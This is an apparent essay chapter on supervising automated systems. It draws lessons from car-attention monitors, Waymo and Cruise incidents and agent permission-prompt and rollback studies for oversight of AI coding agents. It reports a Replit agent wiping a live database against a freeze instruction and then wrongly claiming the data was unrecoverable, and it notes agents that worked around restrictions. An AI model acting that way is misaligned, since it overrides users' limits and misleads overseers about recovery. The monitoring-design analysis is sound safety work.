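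The system had already alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. At the second alert the stopped Honda was in view, and he could still have avoided it by braking fully, at 1 g, as late as about 1.7 seconds before impact. He presumably looked up, because no further alert followed, but by 5 seconds before impact he was looking at the screen again. His glance reset the timer but was too short for him to notice the Honda.

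The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, has a stricter standard. To earn its top rating, a car must warn a driver who looks away for 3 continuous seconds, or whose shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds.

In San Antonio, each of Ford's two alerts came after the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. His total time looking away would therefore have reached 10 seconds by the second alert, unless he had looked ahead for 2 seconds in between, so the European rule might have produced a warning at about the same time as that alert. But none of his later recorded looks at the road was long enough to reset the European count. Unless he looked ahead for 2 of the 3 seconds before the detailed recording begins, the count would have stayed at 10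 seconds or more until the crash, and the car could have kept warning him. It is impossible to know whether he would then have seen the Honda.

In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver's gaze as directed at the windshield for all of the last 5 seconds, but a single image from 2 seconds before impact shows her left hand around a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. The software consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera points up at the driver's face from the steering column, so it can't see a phone between the wheel and the windshield. Adding up the driver's glances away from the road would not have helped, because the system would have recorded each glance at the phone as a look at the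 road.

Earlier systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, used a worse measure of whether the driver was engaged, the torque (turning force) of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Before a crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB reported on in 2017, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, about 1 percent of that time. Even continuous torque would not have shown where the driver was looking, and some drivers defeat such systems by hanging a weight on the wheel. The NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to monitor engagement. It considers Ford's system an improvement because it uses a camera and, in hands-on mode, a torque sensor as well.

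Torque and gaze usually accompany attention but can occur without it. The same is true of signals from a person reviewing an agent's actions, such as being logged in, scrolling to the bottom of a page or clicking "approve". Designers who use any of these signals to monitor a reviewer should assume that a distracted person can produce it, and find out how often that happens.

### Why people stop watching

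According to the NTSB, decades of research in several industries show that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. They become complacent when it usually works well, even if they know its limits. Both Ford drivers were familiar with BlueCruise, and in Tempe a professional operator whose only job was to watch also looked away. As drivers gain experience, they learn which stretches of road the system handles without help and stop watching there, although it will eventually fail on one of them.

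The design of the automation affects how much attention people pay. Research cited by the NTSB found that drivers did more unrelated tasks with a carmaker's later system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. Sharing the steering with the driver improves engagement, because the car holds its lane less precisely and the driver notices and makes small corrections. This works only when the driver's hands are on the wheel, so hands-free systems don't have this benefit.

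In a survey covering three manufacturers, the share of owners who were comfortable treating partial automation as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more unrelated things while driving. Other research found that drivers sometimes see a hazard and still do nothing because they expect the car to respond. Even a perfect attention monitor would not catch this, because the driver is looking at the hazard.

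The NTSB concludes that designing automation to keep drivers involved is a stronger approach than warning them when their attention drifts. For an agent, that could mean giving the supervisor some real decisions, such as choosing between two plans, instead of a stream of activity to watch. The driving research does not show whether this makes people better at noticing an agent's mistakes.

### Watching an agent work

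Much of the public evidence on how people supervise running agents comes from one company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers reach through its API. By default, Claude Code users approved each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. According to a summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*, full automatic approval was on in about 20 percent of new users' sessions and over 40 percent of experienced users'. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns (stretches of work in response to a message) compared with 5 percent for new users. Over three months, the very longest turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

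These figures fit users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual, which would mean they are still paying attention.

But the interruption rate is a weak measure of attention. Users who are asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while users who have turned on automatic approval have to interrupt it, so part of the increase may reflect a different way of stopping the agent. Longer turns also contain more actions that someone might want to stop. Most importantly, the rate does not show how many harmful actions went unnoticed. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, perhaps because the agent worked better or because staff watched it less carefully.

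Continuous watching is even less suitable for an agent than for a car because an agent can act too fast for a person to intervene. A driver can see a stopped vehicle several seconds before reaching it, but a delete command may finish before the user has read it. Someone watching can stop an agent that is wrongly editing one file after another, but cannot reliably stop a single irreversible action, so the agent has to stop and ask before taking one.

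### A wrong answer about a school bus

Companies with driverless vehicles rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a vehicle at its request. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes assistants who help Aurora's driverless trucks with situations such as an unusual road closure but cannot drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. An assistant typically handles a request in seconds, then returns to a pool and takes the next one from another car.

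This arrangement avoids the vigilance problem because nobody has to watch an uneventful road. But the assistant has not followed the trip and knows only what the screen shows.

On January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, and Texas law required it to stay there. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the assistant replied, but nobody was hurt.

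Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the incident happened a month after Waymo's recall over similar behaviour, and that NHTSA is now examining whether the recall worked.

The NTSB's preliminary account leaves out the facts that matter most for designing a monitor. It does not describe what the assistant saw, how long the answer took or whether the assistant could have chosen "can't tell". Nor does it describe what the car's software had detected or how confident it was. The car's question does not necessarily mean the software was unsure, because Waymo said in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that a car may ask for help even when it could proceed confidently.

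The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB has not determined a cause.

Neither the lack of an American driving licence nor an outdated picture seems likely to explain what the assistant did. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises both possibilities. Waymo's assistants without American licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its American centres at 150 milliseconds, much shorter than the time a bus takes to load. It gave only the median, so an unusually long delay remains possible.

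Other explanations are at least as plausible. If the assistant saw a still image, it might have been taken between flashes of the bus's lights. Other traffic was driving past the bus, which could have suggested that its signals were off. The wording may also have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A "No" could answer either one, or could mean only that the assistant saw no lights. There is no direct evidence yet for any of these explanations.

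### How much weight an answer should have

The car had stopped for the bus before asking, so it had some evidence of its own. Whether that evidence should have outweighed the answer depends on how strong it was, how often assistants are wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. The figures below are invented because Waymo has not published any of these quantities.

Suppose assistants give the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, whether or not the signals are on. They then answer "No" 2 percent of the time when the signals are on and 98 percent of the time when they are off, so a "No" divides the odds that the signals are on by 49. If the car's initial probability that they are on is 90 percent, a "No" lowers the odds from 9:1 to 9:49, a probability of about 16 percent.

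Suppose also that driving past a loading bus is 200 times as bad as waiting needlessly. By the threshold rule for false alarms and misses, the car should wait whenever the probability that the signals are on is above 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5 percent.

| Car's own probability that the signals are on | After one "No" | After a second, independent "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
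| 10% | 0.2% | 0.005% |

With these figures, one "No" is enough only when the car's own evidence is weak. If that evidence puts the probability at 50 or 90 percent, the car should stay where it is and get a second answer, even though the assistant is right 98 percent of the time. The second answer has to be independent, because two assistants who look at the same misleading image may make the same mistake, and the figures in the last column would then be far too low.

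When the car and the assistant disagree, the default should be whichever action is easier to undo. Here that was waiting, because the car could still leave later but could not undo driving past the bus. The car also keeps collecting new evidence while it waits. If the software still detected the stop arms after the answer arrived, it could have asked again. Always trusting the car over the assistant would make asking pointless, and a car that mistook a parked bus for a loading one would stay there indefinitely.

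Waymo says that its system can reject an assistant's advice, and the other companies that answered Markey gave similar assurances, which his office argues the Austin case casts doubt on. The assurances may be accurate but apply to a different kind of advice than the car received in Austin. Waymo's example is a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The software could check that suggestion against objects its sensors had detected. A wrong answer about a bus's signals might not put any object in the car's way, so a collision check could miss it. The car could have caught the error only by comparing the answer with its own reading of the lights and stop arms, and the preliminary report does not say whether it made that comparison.

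The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. To measure this, a company could collect cases where the car and the assistant disagreed, find out afterwards which was right, and count how often the assistant's answer corrected an error and how often it caused one. An assistant who is usually right can still make the system worse if their errors fall mainly in cases the car would have handled correctly alone.

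The same reasoning applies to agents, since it depends only on how reliable the evidence is and how much harm the errors would do. A user asked whether a database is a test copy may answer from memory or confuse it with another database that has a similar name. The developer has to measure how often this happens with the agent's actual users.

### Permission prompts

An agent's permission prompt usually lets the user approve or reject an action the agent has already chosen. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of these prompts (Anthropic's account of building auto mode) and later put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of them.

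Testing whether people read prompts requires showing them one they should refuse. In its experiment, Anthropic showed paid testers dangerous commands. They refused about 17 percent of the time when the command came early, and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's automated check performed equally well regardless of how many prompts had come before.

The decline looks like fatigue, but it may also have occurred because the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt were the ones who clicked through quickly. The rates may also be different for engineers working on their own systems. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they had nothing of their own to lose. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because the early rate of 17 percent was already poor.

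The testers in this experiment would have added little to the automated check. The check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and let 116 through. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still misses 11 percent of dangerous commands. On this evidence, routine human approval would stop few of those.

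Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Prompts that appear too often therefore protect less than their design suggests, because many users never see them.

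Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in replacing the prompts.

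Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that agents showed them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of the difference arises because a user may reject a harmless plan when another approach would be better. But a plan is also easier to judge than a request to run one long shell command. The user sees the plan before the work starts, and it describes the purpose of the actions and concerns something the user has an opinion on. If an agent is cleaning up a server, asking once which folders to delete is likely to get a more considered answer than asking 40 times for permission to delete them.

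### Questions that ask for information

An agent can also stop to ask for a missing fact. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Anthropic's study of autonomy found that Claude Code stopped for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. These stops are useful because they do not depend on the user noticing a problem, though an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. The count does not show whether the agent asked at the right moments, whether the answers were correct or how often it failed to ask when it should have.

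Unlike an ordinary permission prompt, a question about a fact may leave the person answering unaware of what the agent will do with the answer. The assistant in Austin received a question about a bus and its signals, with no mention that a "No" would send the car past the bus. Similarly, a user may casually answer "yes" to "Is staging-2 a test copy?" without realising that the agent will then erase it.

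The question should therefore include the consequence: "If staging-2 is a test copy, I will erase it. Is it?" The agent should also accept "I don't know" and treat it as a reason to keep the data, because someone who has to choose between "yes" and "no" may guess.

A supervisor's answer should apply only to the action the agent asked about. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer sometimes accepted an action because the user had approved a similar one earlier. A user who lets an agent erase one test database has given it very little reason to think the next database is safe to erase, since that one may have a similar name but contain live data.

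### Setting up human supervision

Someone designing human supervision for an agent can apply this evidence in four steps.

1. **Measure how many planted errors people catch.** Being present and clicking "approve" are poor evidence of attention. Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing dangerous, because only the text of the prompt had changed. A developer can do the same with realistic mistakes, including some that are hard to spot, and should place them at random points so that early and late results are comparable. The test needs many trials. A reviewer who catches 18 errors out of 20 has a measured rate of 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

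2. **Add up inattention over the session.** Suppose a reviewer approves 20 long commands, 19 of them in under a second each, and spends 10 seconds on the other. A monitor that resets after one careful review would repeat Ford's mistake. A better one would count hurried approvals among the last 20 and require several careful reviews before clearing the count. It could allow fewer hurried approvals when the agent is working on live systems. Reading time is still only a proxy, like gaze, so the developer should check that hurried reviewers really do miss more planted errors. Nobody appears to have published such a test for people supervising agents.

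3. **Show the evidence with the question.** A request to delete "old_backup" should show how many files the folder contains, when anyone last changed them and whether another copy exists. The scaffold should collect these facts directly from the server. If the agent writes the description, a mistaken belief that the folder is obsolete will appear in the description too, and the reviewer will have no way to notice it. The reviewer also needs to see what is missing. If the scaffold could not check for another copy, the prompt should state this instead of leaving the line out.

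4. **Get a second opinion when an answer contradicts strong evidence.** In the earlier database example, five clues put the probability that the data was live at 63 percent. Suppose the user now says that it is a test copy, and users are wrong about this 2 percent of the time. The probability falls to 3.3 percent. If erasing live data is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is 0.1 percent, so the agent should still wait. An equally reliable answer from a second person who has checked separately would reduce the probability to 0.07 percent, and the agent could go ahead. If the second person simply asks the first, the probability stays at 3.3 percent.

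## Choosing what the system does when a monitor fires

The system has to do something while it waits for a second answer. Its fallback policy determines what it does when a monitor fires or when it cannot continue. A driverless car's fallback is usually to stop. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is and what is around it, which the car has to judge using the same sensors and software that have just had trouble.

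### The minimal risk condition

A car's fallback is meant to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this state need not carry the lowest risk available. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that simply pauses in an active lane until remote help arrives, when a human driver would not, is arguably only a Level 3 system.

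The policy assumes that a safe stopped state exists within reach and that the system can tell which state that is. The robotaxi company Cruise had thought about the first assumption in some detail. It sorted faults in its cars into five "degraded states":

1. The car finishes its shift.
2. The car finishes its current trip, under stricter limits if necessary.
3. The car pulls over at the side of the road.
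4. The car slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections.
5. The car stops quickly in its lane.

The less a car can still do, the worse the place where it is allowed to stop. This is sensible, since reaching a better place requires more driving. But the scale measures only the condition of the car, so it doesn't account for a person underneath a car that is working perfectly.

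### Cruise's pullover in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again.

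Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause and released its analysis along with a law firm's report on the company's failure to explain the dragging to regulators (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car followed its fallback policy as written, but it was using wrong information.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would either pull over or stay where it was after a collision, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the software based that choice on the following assessments.

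| Question | The software's answer | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Has the car hit something? | Yes | Yes |
| What kind of object? | Not a vehicle, so treat it as a vulnerable road user | A pedestrian |
| Where was the impact? | On the side | At the front |
| What should the car do? | Stop in the outermost lane | Make an emergency stop and stay there |
| Is it already in an acceptable place? | No | Yes, it was in the outermost lane |

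The software worked out the point of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. At that distance the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar. The lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The last answer was wrong because the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane. If the software had got either answer right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

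In Tempe, the changing labels erased the pedestrian's path. In the Cruise crash, the software's labels also came and went, but this didn't affect the choice of fallback because Cruise treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person. Both systems lost earlier information about the pedestrian. The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her. Koopman argues that a system with that record should not have moved until it had established where she was, including whether she was under the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them.

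A monitor for mechanical faults eventually stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, which made the wheels turn at different speeds, and 5.8 seconds after impact this mismatch put the car into a degraded state. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent's analysis describes the car's response as an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that Cruise's documentation describes gradual slowing, and the car took three more seconds to come to rest.

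Remote assistants connected to the car within about five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen such a quick manoeuvre because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets. Clearing the road is a reasonable aim, since another driver may run into a stationary car, but under the threshold rule for alarms, waiting should have taken priority here. Suppose that moving with a person trapped underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should wait whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 0.01 percent. When a car has just hit what was probably a person and lost track of them, the probability is above that threshold.

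Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 systems. Assuming each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would reach 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years. A fallback error can therefore be too rare to show up in ordinary testing but still be practically certain to occur somewhere in the fleet. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that the new version would have kept the car still on October 2. In the filing, Cruise did not commit to having its cars wait for a person after other collisions.

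### Waymo's cars in the power cut

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city caused trouble by waiting. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

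Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that a car that asks for confirmation waits until someone answers. The first traffic lights failed at around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking or recalling its cars.

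Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition. Under that definition, a stop lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. A hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports these stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", almost twice the number of cars in the area. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

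The waiting still did harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stationary Waymo car blocked it, and a fire crew that had to move another on the way to the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city received most reports of blocked streets between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Taking the fleet out of service was itself a fallback, and it was slow, presumably because cars waiting at dark intersections could not drive to a depot.

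A small overload can produce long waits. Suppose remote assistants can answer 100 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits if 90 requests arrive each minute, but if 110 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are unanswered and the next car waits three minutes. The load is steady on a normal day because cars ask for help at different times and for unrelated reasons, but a blackout gives them all the same reason to ask at once.

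Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That is right about the software that recognised the signals. But having a car wait indefinitely for an answer was a design decision, and it left the car with no fallback if nobody answered.

Smith wrote before Waymo had given its reasons, and his possible explanations included a loss of wireless contact and a badly managed queue. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. In that case, the order in which the cars get answers matters, because the one at the front has to move first. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog, and at the March hearing it described a new system to prioritize urgent problems. It would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it has per car.

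Waymo has made two changes to handle blackouts. A sudden rise in requests from cars about dead traffic lights now alerts its staff, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but neither covers an earthquake that also takes down the mobile network and leaves the cars unable to contact staff.

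### What a fallback takes for granted

Cruise's car acted without waiting for a person, while Waymo's cars waited for people who were busy. A rule of always waiting would have prevented the dragging but made traffic worse during the blackout. A rule of always clearing the road would have eased that traffic but still allowed the dragging.

A fallback is an action like any other, and the system chooses it based on uncertain beliefs, but both companies treated it as the safe part of the design. The event that triggers a fallback often makes those beliefs less reliable. Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian and then used the same tracking to decide where she was. Waymo's cars asked for help because the traffic lights were out, and help was slow because the other cars affected by the outage were asking too.

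A designer can look for this problem before anything goes wrong by listing the conditions each fallback needs to be safe, then checking whether the event that fires the monitor could also make one of them false. No experiment is needed to apply this part of the crash evidence to agents, because it concerns the logic of the policy rather than the machinery of a car.

### Seven fallbacks for an agent

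An agent's scaffold has more options than a car, which can do little except slow down, stop or pull over. The table lists the scaffold's options roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Fallback | What the scaffold does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Holds the action and sends a person a question | Someone who knows the answer will reply in time, and a rule covers the case where nobody does |
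| Retry with less authority | Lets the agent try again with narrower permissions, or on a copy | The first attempt changed nothing, or repeating it does no harm |
| Go read-only | Withdraws permission to change things but lets the agent investigate | The server enforces the limit, including for jobs the agent has already started |
| Pause | Stops the agent and saves its place | The half-finished state harms nobody, and no background job keeps running |
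| Undo | Restores an earlier state | A complete record of that state exists, the scaffold may write it back, and nobody has relied on the change |
| Hand over | Gives the task to a person | The person has the time, the access and an accurate record of what the agent did |
| Shut down | Ends the agent's process and cancels its passwords | The log survives, and someone else can clean up |

The conditions for undoing an action come from *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which adds that a log alone is not enough. Even if the log shows exactly what a record used to contain, the agent may have no right to restore it.

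The scaffold should use the mildest fallback that deals with the danger and whose conditions hold at that moment, rather than trying the fallbacks in the order the table lists them. If an agent is about to email the wrong customer, holding the message and asking is enough. Asking is not enough if the agent has already started a job that deletes files every minute, because the job will keep running while the scaffold waits for an answer.

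Switching the agent to read-only mode or pausing it relies least on the agent's information being correct, if the scaffold or server enforces the restriction. Instructing the agent to stop is much weaker, since some agents have worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Undoing and retrying rely more on the agent's information, because both make new changes and the agent may be wrong about what it has already done.

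Asking a human can fail the way it did in San Francisco. If a company runs 200 agents and a shared login service breaks, all of them may stop and send the same question to the same engineer. If the scaffold groups identical questions, the engineer has to answer only once. The scaffold also needs to limit how long agents wait for an answer, after which each agent switches to a fallback that needs no human input, such as going read-only.

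### A half-finished migration

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies each record and then deletes the original. The company's website reads only the old database until the agent switches it over at the end. After 6,000 records, a monitor fires because the new database is cutting off long addresses. This affects 2 percent of the records, or 120 so far. Meanwhile, customers whose records are still in the old database have made 30 changes to their accounts.

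| Response | Where the records are | What is lost | The website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6,000 in the new database, 4,000 in the old | 120 addresses cut short | Fails for 6,000 customers |
| Continue to the end | All in the new database | About 200 addresses cut short | Works after the switch |
| Copy the 6,000 back | All in the old database | 120 addresses cut short | Works |
| Restore the whole backup from before the move | All in the old database | 30 recent changes | Works |

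Stopping, the obvious fallback, leaves the website broken for most customers. If the agent continues, it repairs the service but damages 80 more addresses. Copying the records back reverses the move but doesn't repair the damaged addresses, because the agent would be copying the versions that are already cut short. Restoring the full backup recovers the addresses but erases the work of customers who had nothing to do with the error.

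A better choice than any of these is for the scaffold to restore only the 6,000 moved records from the backup and leave the other 4,000 alone. This would not overwrite any newer changes, because the website could not find those 6,000 customers after the agent deleted their original records. It requires a backup that includes any changes made just before the move, and a reliable list of the records the agent had touched. The scaffold, not the agent, should keep that list.

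The scaffold should respond differently if the monitor fired because the agent may have confused the live database with a test copy. Restoring the data would then mean writing thousands of records to a database the agent may have misidentified. The scaffold should first pause and check on the server which database is which, even if that leaves the website broken for some minutes.

A different plan would have made most of this unnecessary. The agent could copy all the records without deleting any, compare the two databases, carry over recent changes, switch the website to the new database, and keep the old one for another week. If a monitor fires during the copying, the scaffold can stop, because the website still works and the only leftover is an incomplete copy. The switch needs the strictest check because it is now the riskiest step. Afterwards, customers' changes go only to the new database,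 and going back becomes harder each hour.

An agent's designer can often arrange a task so that the agent can stop safely at nearly every step. A car's designer has less control, because they can't add a hard shoulder to every street in San Francisco.

### The Replit database

A database deletion in July 2025 shows how much can depend on who judges whether a fallback will work. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, and he described the episode publicly as it unfolded. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

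The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not bring the data back. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

Lemkin had asked for a read-only agent, but the freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still change data. After deleting the data, the agent also said wrongly that it could not be recovered. This second error could have done him more harm, because someone who believed it would have started to rebuild the records by hand. The agent said it had "panicked" at empty query results, but its own explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

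Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Neither limit depends on the agent's judgment. Recovery shouldn't either, so the scaffold should look up which backups exist and show them to the user directly.

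### What rollback can restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the text the agent has read and written and the world outside. A scaffold can always cut the text back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only in part. Tools for restoring the text are fairly simple in principle. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, describes a system that saves a version of an agent's entire long-term memory at every change, so a user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier one. The system does not try to undo anything the agent did to outside services.

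In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested restoring an agent's text and working folder together. Their software saves both before the model generates each step. A stuck agent can return to an earlier point of its choice, with a note about what went wrong. They tried this with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, then removed one component at a time.

| Method | Tasks completed |
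|---|---|
| No rollback, continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restore text and files, keep the note | 87.8% |
| Restore the text but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restore the files but not the text | 65.9% |
| Restore both but discard the note | 51.2% |

Full rollback helped a great deal, but two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. Restoring an agent's text but not its files leaves it working from an outdated description of its folder. An agent rolled back without the note is liable to repeat its mistake. A designer who can restore only the text or only the files should therefore test whether rollback helps before switching it on.

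One of the tasks resembles the migration example. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and catalogue a set of files without changing six that were deliberately broken. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. When the agent continued from there, the new broken files it made did not match the originals. When it restarted from the beginning after each failure, it kept the six files but lost its finished repairs, and it failed 26 times. When it went back to just before the wrong command, it completed the task.

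The size of the gain probably depends on how accurate the alarms are. After each failed attempt in the test, the agent received always-correct information about which requirement it had not met. Few monitors in real use are so reliable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. Zhuang and colleagues also started new attempts from 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly. Rollback rescued 30 percent of them and continuing rescued 8 percent, so most still failed with either method.

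They also compared rollback with blocking, in which a separate model reviewed each proposed action and rejected those it considered unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed markedly fewer tasks this way than when it continued without review. The comparison measured completed tasks, not harm prevented, so it is not an argument against blocking dangerous commands. But it suggests that when an action is easy to undo, allowing it and then reversing it can disrupt the agent's work less than blocking it.

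Someone also has to decide when to roll back. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent has a tool for requesting a rollback, but it can supply only a reason, and the request itself changes nothing in the environment. This division is sensible because an agent may well notice that it is repeating itself without making progress, but a faulty agent should not carry out the repair.

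Rollback does not undo actions that reach outside the saved folder, such as a payment or a message, and it can lead the agent to repeat them. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money and then crashes. The scaffold restores the state from before the transfer, so the agent pays again. Banks normally catch repeated transfers by their reference number, but the model generates a new number the second time and the bank accepts it. A dishonest payee could cause the crash on purpose. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. A scaffold can reduce the danger by keeping a list of external actions that rollback does not erase, and checking it before the agent takes another.

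A second action, such as a refund, can compensate for some external actions that can't be undone. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two systems that prepare for this. SagaLLM works out a compensating action for each step when it plans the task, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a separate agent reverses them. Planning the reversal early is attractive because the plan is made before the failure. But a language model writes SagaLLM's compensating actions, so they can be wrong.

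Little research has addressed how to undo external effects. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, and very few of those covered effects such as payments and deletions.

Even local files and databases are harder to restore than they look. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer change it afterwards. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions kept both when the edits were in different paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row somebody else had since added. The database then matched its original state, so comparing it with the original would not have revealed the lost row.

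They also sorted 536 real tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, their draft list puts 115 in the least recoverable class. The list is far from settled. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the list, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about circumstances that a label on a tool cannot capture, such as whether an outsider might already have seen the change.

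A developer who plans to rely on undo should therefore test it on a copy of the real system before letting the agent change the real one. During the test, a second program should keep writing to the same data while the agent works. After the undo, the developer should check that it removed the agent's changes and kept the other program's.

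## Adding an independent check on the agent's actions

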